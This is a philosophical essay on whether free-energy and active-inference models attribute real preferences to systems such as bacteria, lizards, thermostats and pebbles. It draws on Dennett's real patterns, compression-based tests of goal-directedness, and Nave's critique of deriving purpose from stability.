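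*The empire strikes back* accepts a similar consequence. It treats "inference within a model" as the special case in which a scientist models a physical system as if it were inferring the causes of its sensory states. It adds that an instrumentalist needs no deep philosophical distinction between this and any other use of a model. This view is consistent, but it makes the preference part of how the scientist models the bacterium, which is close to what van Es argued.

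### A realism of structure

Structural realists hold that successful theories are right about how things are related, even if they are wrong about what those things are. Friston, Wiese and Hobson call this view perhaps the most tenable way to understand the link they draw between a system's physical states and its beliefs. *Bayesian realism and structural representation* (2022) uses a version of structural realism to defend treating Markov blankets as the boundaries of organisms.

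Beni (2024), in *Measure for Measure*, offers a more modest version. He replaces a reality independent of any mind with reality from the perspective of a thinking creature, and measures how realistic a model is by its balance of accuracy and generality. Volterra's predator-prey equations, for example, ignore the physiology of fish and whether the water is salty or brackish. Beni argues that adding such details would not necessarily make the equations more realistic, because they already capture how the two populations affect each other. A model that fitted every detail of one sea would be useless for another. His measure is a model's accuracy minus its complexity, which is variational free energy with the sign reversed.

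This is a sensible way to choose between models, but an instrumentalist could adopt it unchanged, because someone who cares only about prediction also wants to avoid models that fit one set of data too closely to work on another. It doesn't help us choose between the two models of the bacterium either, since they are equally accurate and almost equally simple.

### The same dispute about utility

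Decision theorists have had a version of this argument for decades. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's choices meet certain conditions, such as preferring A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, then those choices maximise expected utility for some set of probabilities and utilities. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. Representation theorems, as such results are called, allow us to say that a person chooses as if maximising expected utility. They also raise the question of whether the person's mind contains any probabilities or utilities.

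The uniqueness in these theorems depends on assuming that people maximise expected utility. Lyle Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000) shows that we can represent the same choices with a different measure of belief and a different decision rule. His measure multiplies each probability by 9 and adds 1. A lizard that gives sun a probability of 0.9 and shade 0.1 then has beliefs of 9.1 and 1.9. These add up to 11, but certainty is 10, so they are not probabilities on any scale. If the lizard subtracts 1 from each number before weighing the outcomes, it makes the same choices as before. The theorems alone therefore cannot establish that the lizard's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

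Many economists are untroubled by this because they use utility only to summarise choices. Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2016), in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics*, call this view behaviourism. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real mental states. They argue that we have reason to accept these states, as we do electrons, because our best theories need them. A mentalist can also use evidence other than choices, such as what people say. Dietrich and List do not think that economists should replace talk of preferences with talk of brain processes, and they hold that a preference can be real even if nobody has found a neuron that encodes it.

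Samir Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the better reading depends on our purpose. We should treat people's utilities as psychologically real if we want to describe and explain how they choose, but we need the behaviourist reading if we want to say how they ought to choose. On that reading, telling people to maximise expected utility amounts to telling them to keep their preferences consistent, and a representation theorem can support that advice.

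Free-energy models of animals are meant to describe and explain, so Okasha's argument seems to favour the mentalist reading. "It went to the rock because it prefers warmth" explains little if "prefers warmth" only summarises where the lizard went. This gives us a reason to want real preferences in our explanations, but it does not show that a bacterium has them. A chemist can explain a bacterium's tumbling by its receptors without mentioning utility. Dietrich and List's case for human preferences is stronger because we have no comparable explanation of what people buy or whom they marry.

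### From real structure to real preferences

Suppose a free-energy model correctly describes the bacterium's structure, so that rising sugar does make it tumble less, by the amounts given above. We can be realists about that dependence, as van Es is and as Kirchhoff and colleagues are. To find a preference in it, we would have to divide the dependence into what the bacterium expects and what it wants.

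We cannot do this from the dependence alone. When sugar was rising, the score for running exceeded the score for tumbling by 2.197 nats. Leaving aside any value of information, the bacterium could expect a run to raise its chance of finding sugar by 0.5 and have a log-preference for sugar of 4.394, or it could expect an increase of 0.25 and have a log-preference of 8.788. If we also halve its expectations in the other condition, both versions tumble at the same rates throughout. If a single chain of reactions leads from the receptor to the flagella, and no part of it fixes the expectation separately from the preference, nothing in the bacterium makes either version more correct.

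A programmed agent that stores its preference distribution separately is different, because a realist about the agent's whole structure is also a realist about that part. The same would be true of a lizard if experimenters found a preference in its brain that they could alter separately. Attributing a steady-state preference, however, commits us only to a claim about how often the system is in each state.

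So realism about a model's structure extends to preferences when the model represents them separately and the system has a part that corresponds to them. A thermostat's dial is such a part, but nothing in a bacterium's single chain of reactions is. Dennett would object to this division, because he thinks a preference can be real without a separate part inside the system that corresponds to it.

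## Can preferences be real patterns without being inner states?

On Dennett's view, we can find a preference in the patterns of a system's behaviour without first finding a part that stores it. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he compares beliefs and other mental states to centres of gravity. Nobody could find a lizard's centre of gravity by dissection, but it helps us predict when the lizard will topple off a rock. One critic of the comparison thought centres of gravity were obviously useful fictions, while another thought they were obviously real.

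### Three ways to predict a thermostat

Dennett distinguishes three stances for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's physical make-up. From the design stance, we assume that its parts will do their usual jobs. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do, given its beliefs and desires. A physicist could calculate how far a thermostat's metal strip will bend as the room cools. An electrician who recognises the device can predict that it will switch the heating on when the room is colder than the dial setting. We could also say that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees.

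Moving from physics to design to intentions usually saves effort but loses some accuracy. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that the mathematician John Conway invented. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. At each tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two neighbours are on, turns or stays on if exactly three are, and is otherwise off. We can predict everything that happens on the grid from this rule. Some groups of cells, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid, and others, called eaters, destroy gliders. We can predict a good deal just by tracking gliders and eaters, though there is a small risk that stray debris will make the prediction wrong.

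In principle, one could build a computer from these shapes and run a chess program on it. Someone who realised what the grid was doing could predict its next move by looking for the best move, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. No cell contains the aim of giving checkmate, but a person who attributes that aim to the whole arrangement will often predict its moves correctly.

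### Descriptions shorter than the data

Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, even if nobody has thought of that description. He offers this test because useful predictions do not by themselves show that a pattern is real. Suppose a picture has ten rows of 90 dots, each black or white. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the picture is five black bars with a few stray dots, we can use fewer bits by sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions. As the number of stray dots grows, so does the list, until the description is no shorter than the original 900 bits.

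The emptiest free-energy attributions fail this test. The prior that puts all its weight on a lizard's ten-day record takes 10 bits to specify, the same as a list of the ten choices. After 1,000 days, both would take 1,000 bits. By contrast, the prior in the mountain car problem names one of 1,024 states as the destination, which takes only 10 bits however long the drive lasts. Combined with a fixed-length model of how the car moves, that destination is enough to derive the car's whole detour.

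Suppose a thermostat makes 1,000 choices between "on" and "off", and half of them are "on". Listing them takes about 1,000 bits. If we already have a record of the room's temperature, we can use the rule "on below 20 degrees" instead. Suppose the rule is wrong 2% of the time, perhaps because of a sticky switch. The exceptions then cost an average of

0.02 × log₂(1/0.02) + 0.98 × log₂(1/0.98) = 0.141 bits per choice

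or about 141 bits in all, plus the length of the rule. The rule describes a real pattern.

We could also say that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and that the heater warms the room. This description implies the same choices as the rule, so it has the same exceptions and also takes about 141 bits, plus the length of the goal and the fact about the heater. So far the goal does no better than the rule. If we move the thermostat to a draughtier room, a timetable of when it used to switch on will no longer predict its choices, but the rule and the goal both will.

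To separate them, we have to change what the switch does. Suppose someone replaces the heater with an air conditioner. An ordinary thermostat will still turn it on below 20 degrees, making a cold room colder. A more elaborate controller might learn what its switch now does and start turning the air conditioner on above 20 degrees.

| After the change | Ordinary thermostat | Controller that learns |
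|---|---|---|
| Choice in a cold room | On | Off |
| "On below 20 degrees" | Still predicts | Fails |
| "It wants 20 degrees" | Fails | Still predicts |

We could write another rule for the air conditioner, and others for a fan and a motorised window, but the list would grow with each new piece of equipment. If the controller can learn to use them all, the same goal covers every case. The ordinary thermostat's "goal", by contrast, is a real pattern only while its switch is connected to a heater. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also connects having goals with coping well in unfamiliar settings.

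Compression alone does not show that a pattern is a preference. The bent coin that lands heads 88.1% of the time passes Dennett's test, since we could record 1,000 tosses in about 526 bits. But we can shorten the record that much just by knowing how often the coin lands heads, and saying that it prefers heads shortens it no further. A steady-state preference has the same weakness, because it only describes how often a system is in each state. To decide whether a pattern is a preference, we have to compare the intentional description with descriptions that don't mention goals.

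### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by how its outputs depend on its past inputs and outputs, and an agent by a goal and the actions that best serve it. An observer starts with even odds between the two kinds of description, calculates how probable the observed behaviour is under each, and applies Bayes' rule. The negative natural logarithm of the behaviour's probability under a description acts as a description length, in nats.

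Their three informal examples compare explaining a system by its goal with explaining it by its mechanism. A falling stone follows a parabola. Newton's laws give that path directly, but if we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it takes that path. A thermostat is on a "knife edge" because its rule and its goal are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plays well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would mostly be a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short.

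In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wanted to reach one of the balloons. Each possible device chose its move based on what was in front of it and the direction of its last move. There are 24 such situations and four moves, so there are about 280 trillion possible devices even without randomness. Both kinds of description allowed for occasional mistakes.

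| Path of the triangle | Cost as a device (nats) | Cost as an agent (nats) | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

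For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the odds in favour of an agent were more than 900 to one. The inefficient triangle also counted as an agent, because its balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The description of it as an agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.1 nats (lower is better), worse than the 64.5 for a device, but the description of it as an agent that could switch goals scored only 30.3.

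These results also show the method's limits. Listing the random path's 100 moves, each in one of four directions, takes 138.6 nats, less than either description of the path. Neither description compresses the path, so on Dennett's test neither captures a pattern, yet Bayes' rule gives the device a probability of 0.92 because the observer has no third option. Similarly, the observer couldn't consider whether the triangle that turned at walls wanted to avoid them, because all four possible goals were balloons. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* points out that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grids, and tries a related approach in more complex environments.

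Since every system can be described in intentional terms, we also need a way to rank the descriptions. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework lacks one, although they consider it a crucial part of Dennett's idea. We can rank descriptions by length. The pebble's free-energy preference ranks low because we calculated it from the flow equations, so it can't give the same predictions more briefly.

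### Do the attributed beliefs make sense over time?

Another test, besides length, is whether a system's internal states could stand for beliefs that change as Bayes' rule requires. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) sets out this test using an *interpretation map*, which assigns to each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden states of an imagined world. If an input moves the system from one state to another, the belief assigned to the new state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and that input.

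Suppose a device contains a counter that goes up by one after each warm reading and down by one after each cold one. We can interpret a count of n as a belief that the odds are 3ⁿ to one that the device is in the sun, where warmth has a probability of 0.75 in the sun and 0.25 in the shade. A count of 0 then stands for a probability of 0.5, a count of 1 for 0.75 and a count of 2 for 0.9. By Bayes' rule, a warm reading should triple the odds, and adding one to the counter does exactly that. If warm readings added two instead, this interpretation would fail, though another might succeed. (Virgo and colleagues give a similar example in which the machine works out which of two biased coins is producing its inputs.)

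This requirement is very strict. If any state of a machine can follow any other, whatever the input, then all its states must stand for the same belief, because every state that can follow a given state and input must stand for the same updated belief. Virgo and colleagues prove this for finite machines and conclude that such machines have only trivial interpretations. If the result extends to continuous systems, it would exclude the pebble, whose random fluctuations can carry it from any set of temperatures to any other. It might also exclude a lizard's brain, if noise could occasionally move the brain from any state to any other. A test that a system can fail because of a one-in-a-billion accident is too strict for biology, so we would need a version that tolerates approximation.

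The requirement also allows many interpretations. The counter fits equally well if we assume that warmth has a probability of 0.9 in the sun and 0.1 in the shade, and then a count of 1 stands for a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.75. Nothing about how the counter works makes one interpretation better, though Virgo and colleagues leave open that a designer's intentions or an evolutionary history might. The imagined world need not resemble the real one either. If someone in a laboratory fed the device coin tosses, we could still interpret it as reasoning consistently, but wrongly, about the sun.

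A counter that only forms beliefs has no preferences. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals by treating a system as if it were solving a decision problem, in which an agent cannot see the state of the world directly and earns rewards that depend on that state and on its actions. The system's states must stand for beliefs that update by Bayes' rule, and its output in each state must be the best action given those beliefs. The rewards exist only in the interpretation, and the system never receives them.

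One example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. It produces one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is higher. We can interpret the number as the probability that the hidden world is in the first of two states. Under this interpretation, the number changes according to Bayes' rule for a decision problem published in 1978, and the best action changes at a probability of 0.1188.

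This excludes machines whose beliefs and actions do not fit together, as well as systems that only approximate Bayesian inference, which is all the free-energy account usually requires of a brain. Biehl and Virgo say they chose their assumptions for precision, not because those assumptions are especially realistic for living things.

Consistency still doesn't exclude trivial preferences. For any deterministic machine, we can imagine a world that contains a duplicate of its internal state, which changes in step with it. We can then interpret the machine as being certain of the duplicate's state and as earning a reward for doing whatever it in fact does in that state. Under this interpretation, its beliefs obey Bayes' rule and its actions are optimal. But describing the goal requires describing the whole machine, so the attribution doesn't shorten our description and fails Dennett's test. The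 consistency requirement, in turn, excludes short descriptions in which beliefs change without evidence. An attribution that passes both tests is much harder to make up after the fact.

### What if two patterns fit equally well?

Suppose Brown predicts a lizard's movements by assuming that it prefers warmth, and Jones by assuming that it prefers to be out of the wind. Each is right nine times in ten, but they are wrong on different days. Dennett accepts that two patterns like these could be equally real. Each observer treats the other's successes as noise, and both would make money by betting on their predictions. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison makes the problem look too easy, because rival interpretations can disagree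 about what a person will do next, and there may be no further fact about which of them is correct.

We could often settle the question about the lizard by offering it a warm, windy rock, or by looking for more regularities in its mistakes. Dennett accepts that this might work in many cases, but not that it must work in all of them. Some ambiguities in free-energy models, such as where to set the zero for log-preferences, are more like Davidson's temperature scales.

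The incompetent lizard that wants to be cold is a harder case, since its description is almost as short as the competent lizard's. But the intentional stance assumes that a system is roughly rational, so it excludes permanent incompetence. Dennett also notes that we can reject an interpretation if its defenders must attribute ever more far-fetched beliefs to the agent. His example is a woman who fires a gun, supposedly because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates.

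This reply is reasonable, but it means the data alone do not determine the preference. A genuine tie is most damaging to the literal reading, because on that reading only one of the two preferences is the lizard's own, whereas Dennett can call both patterns real.

### Does compression depend on the language?

If we invented a language in which the letter Z meant "what the lizard did on those ten days", we could describe that behaviour with one letter. Dennett answers a similar objection about pictures by arguing that such a name has to belong to a general system that could also name every other picture. For pictures of 900 dots, that system needs 900 bits per picture. Likewise, in a language that could name any ten-day record of the lizard, the names would take 10 bits on average if all the records were equally likely.

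Program lengths can still differ between general-purpose programming languages, but only up to a limit, because we can translate a program from one language into another by adding an interpreter of fixed length. The thermostat's rule saves more than 800 bits over 1,000 choices and would save ten times as much over 10,000, so for a long enough record the choice of language doesn't affect whether the rule is a real pattern.

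It can, however, affect whether we call the pattern a preference. Orseau and colleagues point out that one can turn any description of an agent into a description of a device by adding a program that works out the agent's best actions. Conversely, one can describe any device as an agent rewarded for doing what the device does. Both additions have a fixed length, so however long we watch, neither kind of description can have more than a fixed advantage over the other, and a change of description language might reverse a small advantage. This is another reason the thermostat is a borderline case.

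For a lizard that finds warmth by many routes, the problem may be less serious than it looks. If the shortest description of the lizard as a device contains a planner and the goal of getting warm, that description still includes the preference under another name.

Counting the time a computer needs, as well as the length of the program, makes a larger difference. For example, the cells that make up the chess player in the Game of Life follow a very short rule, but applying it takes an enormous amount of computation. Someone then has to decide how many bits a given amount of time should count for. Orseau and colleagues also warn that if the planning in the agent description isn't counted, nearly everything may look like an agent, and they suggest offsetting this with an extra penalty on complicated goals. They acknowledge that the result is relative to the observer.

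The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a collection of Dennett's essays, suggests another way to limit the choice. Dennett considers a single signal, but if we only want to reproduce the statistics of many signals, we can build a minimal model that predicts as well as any pattern in the signals can. We could use such a model to judge how much predictive power an attribution of preference loses. But the model would consist of states and transitions, and we would still have to decide whether a goal summarized them well.

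### Could every pattern be real?

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that neither short descriptions nor successful predictions can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any set of data can be written as the sum of any pattern and some noise. How well a pattern compresses the data depends partly on that noise, which may have nothing to do with whatever caused the pattern. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, they all are. Applied to preferences, this conclusion would bring back the triviality that Dennett's test was meant to exclude.

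Suppose power cuts interrupt the thermostat so often that a timetable of the cuts describes its record better than the rule about 20 degrees does. This is a problem for anyone who accepts only the most economical pattern, because they must now reject the rule even though the thermostat works as before. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross come close to that view, since they require that no simpler pattern make the same predictions. Dennett requires only that a pattern do better than a list, which the rule could still do.

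With enough noise, the rule would fail Dennett's test too, even though its cause would still be there. Dennett accepts this consequence for the pictures. One of them looks like pure noise, although the same program that drew the black bars produced it, and he finds the idea of an indiscernible pattern close to self-contradictory. McAllister's view is better if we want to know what causes the data. We should not conclude from a noisy record that a lizard has no preferences.

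McAllister also objects that a pattern never disappears from new data but only fits with more noise, and that any limit on how much noise to allow would be arbitrary. But the point at which using the pattern is no better than guessing is a limit that isn't arbitrary. The prior built from the lizard's ten-day record reaches that point on the eleventh day. Reaching it is enough to identify an attribution as trivial, even if it does not settle which patterns correspond to causes.

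To find causes, we need more than one source of data. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman argues that science accepts an object as real when different kinds of measurement converge on it, as they did on atoms. Ladyman thinks the Game of Life is misleading because we can identify a glider only from the cells on the grid. With a lizard, we could compare its choices with how fast it runs towards warmth, how much food it will give up for warmth, and perhaps its neural activity. If a single preference predicted all of these, we would have much better evidence for it than from choices alone.

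### Does a pattern explain anything?

A description can predict well without explaining. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down won't make it rain. Dennett nevertheless holds that finding a predictive pattern of the right kind means finding a causal power, something we can vary to make a difference. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing the sign's meaning will affect the crowd more than changing its colour or typeface. We explain the crowd by what people believe and want, although nobody has traced the process through their brains.

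The barometer shows that prediction alone does not establish a causal power, but in Dennett's example we can also vary what the sign means and watch the crowd change. Ladyman likewise expects real patterns to support claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. The learning controller meets this standard. It switched off in a cold room because its switch worked a cooler, which would have taken the room further from 20 degrees. If the switch had worked a heater, the controller would have switched on. The bent coin's preference for heads supports no comparable claim and describes only how often the coin lands heads.

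The explanation doesn't require any part of the controller to contain the number 20. A bird's wing likewise conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour comes from a matching pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett uses another set of pictures to show that a process can produce order without containing a template for it. He began with blurred bands of dots, then repeatedly chose a strip of three dots at random and changed all three to the majority colour. The bands gradually sharpened into bars much like those in the first set, where a program had drawn exact bars and then added noise. He suggests that evolution and learning can produce rational behaviour in a similar way.

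### A middle position for some systems

Dennett declines to say whether his view is realism or instrumentalism, because he thinks "the view itself is clearer than either of the labels". Part of it is realist, since whether a goal still predicts the controller's choices after a change of equipment does not depend on anyone's interests, or on anyone having thought to describe the controller that way. Someone who could calculate the movement of every atom would not need the goal to predict those choices, but would miss a regularity if they didn't notice that the goal predicts them. An instrumentalist who accepts all this, and adds only that the preference is not a separate part of the controller, disagrees with Dennett about little more than the word "real".

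The position is less stable where an intentional description has no clear advantage. Whether to describe an ordinary thermostat as having a goal can depend on the observer's programming language or tolerance for noise, and in such cases the view becomes a form of instrumentalism. The bacterium is probably a borderline case, since two tumbling rates describe it about as briefly as a preference for sugar does. The intentional description has a clear advantage for a lizard that climbs, digs or waits to get warm, and changes its method when the old one fails. We can reasonably say that such a lizard prefers warmth without knowing how its brain is organised, but this doesn't settle whether warmth matters to it.

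## Does an as-if preference amount to caring?

Some things are good for a system without mattering to it. Fresh oil is good for an engine, but only because somebody wants the engine to run. Rain is good for a tree regardless of what anybody wants, yet few people think that a tree minds a drought. If warmth matters to a lizard, the lizard has a stake in being warm that an engine does not have in being oiled.

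An account of caring has to explain how something can matter to an animal such as a lizard, and how things can go well or badly for it, regardless of what an observer thinks or finds useful to say. These requirements leave open the disputed question of whether caring also requires conscious feeling. There are three main arguments that a free-energy preference falls short of caring, and each is stronger against some kinds of preference than others.

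### If pebbles have preferences

The simplest argument starts from how widely the physical account applies.

1. Anything to which the free-energy derivation applies has a preference, in the sense of a steady-state density.
2. The derivation applies to some things that care about nothing, such as pebbles.
3. So having a preference in this sense is not enough for caring.

This argument does not depend on the derivation covering everything that persists. One counterexample is enough, and the pebble with four temperatures meets even the strictest conditions.

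The mathematics gives us no reason to think that temperature matters to a pebble, because we arrived at the pebble's preference by renaming the logarithm of a probability. Someone could still argue that pebbles care about something. The abstract of Friston's talk *The Physics of Science* (2023) suggests that life is an inevitable property of any dynamical system with a Markov blanket, and if a pebble is alive in that sense, perhaps it also cares a little about its temperature. Nave (2022), in the doctoral thesis *Every body’s gotta eat*, calls this sort of view "mathematically-motivated animism".

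But caring could still be a special kind of free-energy minimisation, even if not everything that minimises free energy cares. Similarly, a rusting nail undergoes a chemical reaction without digesting anything, but it does not follow that digestion involves anything beyond chemistry. If caring is a kind of free-energy minimisation, we would need to know what distinguishes it from other kinds.

### Nave's argument from triviality

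In *A Drive to Survive*, Nave (2025) bases a broader criticism on the same fact. Under the free-energy principle, the drive for self-preservation is the single requirement that a living system keep showing the same most likely pattern of activity. Any stable inanimate system also meets this requirement, so Nave concludes that the principle cannot explain how purpose arises in living things.

Nave's thesis traces the problem to W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Ashby argued in the mid-twentieth century that survival is only the stability of certain essential variables. On this view, a pendulum coming to rest "selects" its equilibrium, and an animal does the same with more complicated machinery. Ashby wanted to remove purpose from the science of behaviour. Free-energy researchers kept much of his analysis but still wrote about imperatives and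 agents that actively maintain themselves. In 2010, Friston presented maintaining order as what distinguishes biological systems from other self-organising ones, but he later extended the free-energy principle to things in general.

According to Nave, the principle was supposed to explain distinctively biological purpose, but as its triviality has become apparent, advocates have begun to use it to eliminate the idea of such a purpose. Nave thinks they have drawn the wrong conclusion, and this seems right. A set of scales gives the same reading for a lizard just before and just after it dies, but we do not conclude that nothing has changed. A theory that describes organisms and pendulums in the same way may likewise have left out the difference between them.

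One proposal from advocates is that genuine agents differ from other systems in having more complex ways of minimising free energy, which take account of future events and of what would happen if they acted differently. Nave finds this proposal in work by Friston, Wiese and Hobson. Her counterexample is the control centre (ECC) of Britain's electricity grid, which monitors millions of sensors, forecasts demand and keeps the grid at 400 kilovolts. It also depends to some extent on its own success, because its backup generators would eventually run out in a long blackout. A power cut would certainly matter to us, but Nave asks, "does the ECC itself care?"

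The control centre anticipates events far better than a bacterium does. If caring depended on this kind of complexity, the control centre would be the better candidate for it. Nave thinks that a bacterium probably cannot care either, but that it has needs of its own, and so has something it could in principle learn to care about.

Another proposal is that living things are distinctive because their states keep circulating rather than simply returning to a resting point. Nave replies that planets in orbit and the water cycle also circulate.

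A review in *Perception* calls the book timely and incisive, and one in *History and Philosophy of the Life Sciences* calls it an important reference on the limits of physical reductionism. Both assessments come from extracts on a bookseller's page, where one would expect praise.

Nave's objection to deriving purpose from stability alone succeeds. It does not show that advocates are wrong to eliminate biological purpose, since a difference may or may not be important whether or not a theory includes it. To show that they are wrong, Nave relies on a positive account of organisms as systems that would fall apart without their own activity, and this account needs a separate defence.

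### Who interprets the interpreter?

Another argument concerns the instrumental reading.

1. On the instrumental reading, a system has a preference only in the sense that describing it that way serves some observer's purposes.
2. An observer with purposes is someone to whom things matter.
3. If things mattered to that observer only because another observer found it useful to say so, the other observer would need purposes too, and so on without end.
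4. So at least some caring does not depend on interpretation.

Nave similarly argues that an instrumentalist must eventually explain what makes us so special that other things can have purposes relative to ours.

An instrumentalist can't escape the regress by making the attributions circular. Suppose Ann cares about things because Ben finds it useful to describe her that way, and Ben cares about things because Ann finds it useful to describe him that way. Some circular dependence is harmless. For example, a banknote has value because each of us expects others to accept it, but people who accept banknotes already want food and shelter, which the notes can buy. Ann and Ben have no prior wants like these, and neither can find a description useful until something matters to one of them.

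The argument therefore works against anyone who thinks that all caring is instrumental, but it does not show that lizards care. An instrumentalist could consistently hold that things really matter to people and that lizards only behave as if things mattered to them, but would then need to explain where between lizards and people caring begins.

One can also be an instrumentalist about the models, as van Es is, without being one about the animals. Someone with this view can still think that a lizard really works to stay alive and really minds being cold, as long as they do not infer either from the model.

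The argument does not apply to Dennett's real patterns, because goals of that kind do not depend on an observer's purposes. The controller that learned to keep a room at 20 degrees has such a goal. But caring requires more than a goal that is independent of observers, and the controller could have its goal whether or not a cold room is bad for it.

### An animal that prefers to be hungry

Caring also requires the possibility of failure, which leads to an argument about norms, the standards by which things go well or badly.

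1. On the physical account, a system prefers the states that it occupies most often.
2. A system cannot spend most of its time outside the states that it occupies most of the time.
3. Someone can go without what they care about for most of their life.
4. So a preference on the physical account is not the same as caring.

A person who has been in pain for thirty years can want relief the whole time. But on the physical account, the robot trapped in the cold cellar counts as preferring the cold because it stays there.

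The difficulty is clearer with hunger, because many healthy animals are hungry much of the time. Suppose an animal is hungry 70% of the time and fed 30% of the time. Hunger has a surprise of −ln 0.7, or 0.357 nats, and being fed has a surprise of −ln 0.3, or 1.204 nats. Hunger is less surprising, so the animal counts as preferring it, and each meal moves the animal to a less preferred state.

We can also compare its life with other animals' lives by calculating the average surprise of each animal's states under its own density.

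| Time spent hungry | Surprise of hunger | Surprise of being fed | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.204 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 70% | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |

Average surprise measures how predictable a life is, so a miserable life can do well by this measure if it is predictable. The animal that is usually fed and the one that is usually hungry do equally well, and a third that is hungry 90% of the time does best.

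A defender could object that "hungry" is not a single state. If we divide hunger into seven grades that each take up 10% of the animal's time, each has a surprise of 2.303 nats. Being fed, at 1.204 nats, is now the most preferred state. But if we also divide being fed into three grades of 10% each, all ten states are equally probable and the animal has no preference. The animal's life is the same in all three descriptions. Unless something in the animal determines how to divide up its states, its preference depends on the modeller's choice of categories, and an account of caring has to avoid that dependence on an observer.

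The argument does not apply to stored preferences, such as a preference for warmth that a modeller might give the robot, because these can go unmet for years. But we can ask where a stored preference came from and whether satisfying it would be good for the robot.

### Agents that learned to seek holes

An agent's preferences could come from its own experience. Sajid and colleagues tested this in a nine-square version of FrozenLake, with a Frisbee on one square and a hole on another. The agents started with no preference among the three possible scores (positive for the Frisbee, negative for the hole and neutral elsewhere). They learned preferences by counting how often they observed each score, with every count starting at one, and treating scores with higher counts as more preferred.

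An agent that fell into a hole could not get out, so it kept observing the negative score. Agents that met a hole first came to prefer holes, and those that repeatedly found the Frisbee came to prefer it. When Sajid and colleagues also let agents learn how the lake worked, the agents explored at first but learned to prefer hiding in holes. After five trials, the agent went straight to the hole.

A simplified calculation shows why the first few outcomes matter so much. If all three counts start at one and each fall adds one to the count for the negative score, five falls bring the counts to six, one and one. The negative score then has a preferred probability of 0.75, and the positive score has 0.125. The agent prefers the hole to the Frisbee by ln 6, or 1.79 nats, although it has never found the Frisbee and so could not have compared the two.

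Sajid and colleagues consider such an agent successful. They say the ultimate goal in active inference is to persist over time and maintain a coherent phenotype, meaning a consistent set of characteristics and behaviours. An agent that reliably seeks holes does this just as well as one that reliably seeks Frisbees.

These agents could not have learned the wrong preference, because whichever outcome they met most often became the standard. Nor did they learn to want what was bad for them. We think of the hole as bad because we know the rules of the game, but nothing bad happens to a program when its position on a grid matches a square marked "hole". An animal, however, can learn a preference that is bad for it. A young lizard raised in a cold box might come to seek out cold places, where it would digest its food badly, and it needs to digest its food whatever it has become used to.

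A learned preference can still go unmet. If we filled in the holes, an agent that preferred them would keep looking for one, frustrated, until newer outcomes outweighed the holes in its counts. In the simplified version, six Frisbees would be enough to make the Frisbee its favourite. The person in pain, however, does not come to want the pain just because it has become the most familiar sensation.

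### Does viability supply the missing standard?

A defender could reply that the hunger example uses the wrong density. The relevant density may be that of the phenotype, meaning what is characteristic of that kind of animal, and we can compare an individual's life with that.

Suppose animals of this kind are typically hungry 30% of the time. Relative to that norm, an individual that is hungry 70% of the time has an average surprise of 0.7 × 1.204 + 0.3 × 0.357, or 0.950 nats, compared with 0.611 for a typical animal. By this measure its life is going worse than normal, as we would expect, and it can stay that way until the animal dies.

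Defining an animal's preferred states as those typical of its kind is an improvement, but we have to decide which animals to include. If we include all of them, a long famine would make hunger typical and therefore preferred. Most sea turtles die before adulthood, so an early death is typical of them and would also count as preferred. If we include only the animals that are doing well, we are relying on the difference between doing well and doing badly, which the sample was supposed to explain.

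Another way to set the standard is by viable states, the ones in which an organism can go on living. Van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, describes the free-energy principle as characterising living systems by how they actively work to stay within such states. Which states are viable need not depend on an observer, since a lizard will die if its body gets too hot whether or not anyone observes it.

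However, viability and probability don't always coincide. A rare meal may keep an animal alive, and a common parasite may slowly kill it. If we start with the states in which the animal survives and give them a high probability, the free-energy model will correctly describe an animal that avoids death. But we will have put viability into the model ourselves, and calling those states "preferred" will add nothing. Sajid and colleagues instead start from learned outcomes and suggest that these support an agent's viability because the agent can achieve them. By that standard, a hole is as viable as anywhere else, so viability no longer excludes anything.

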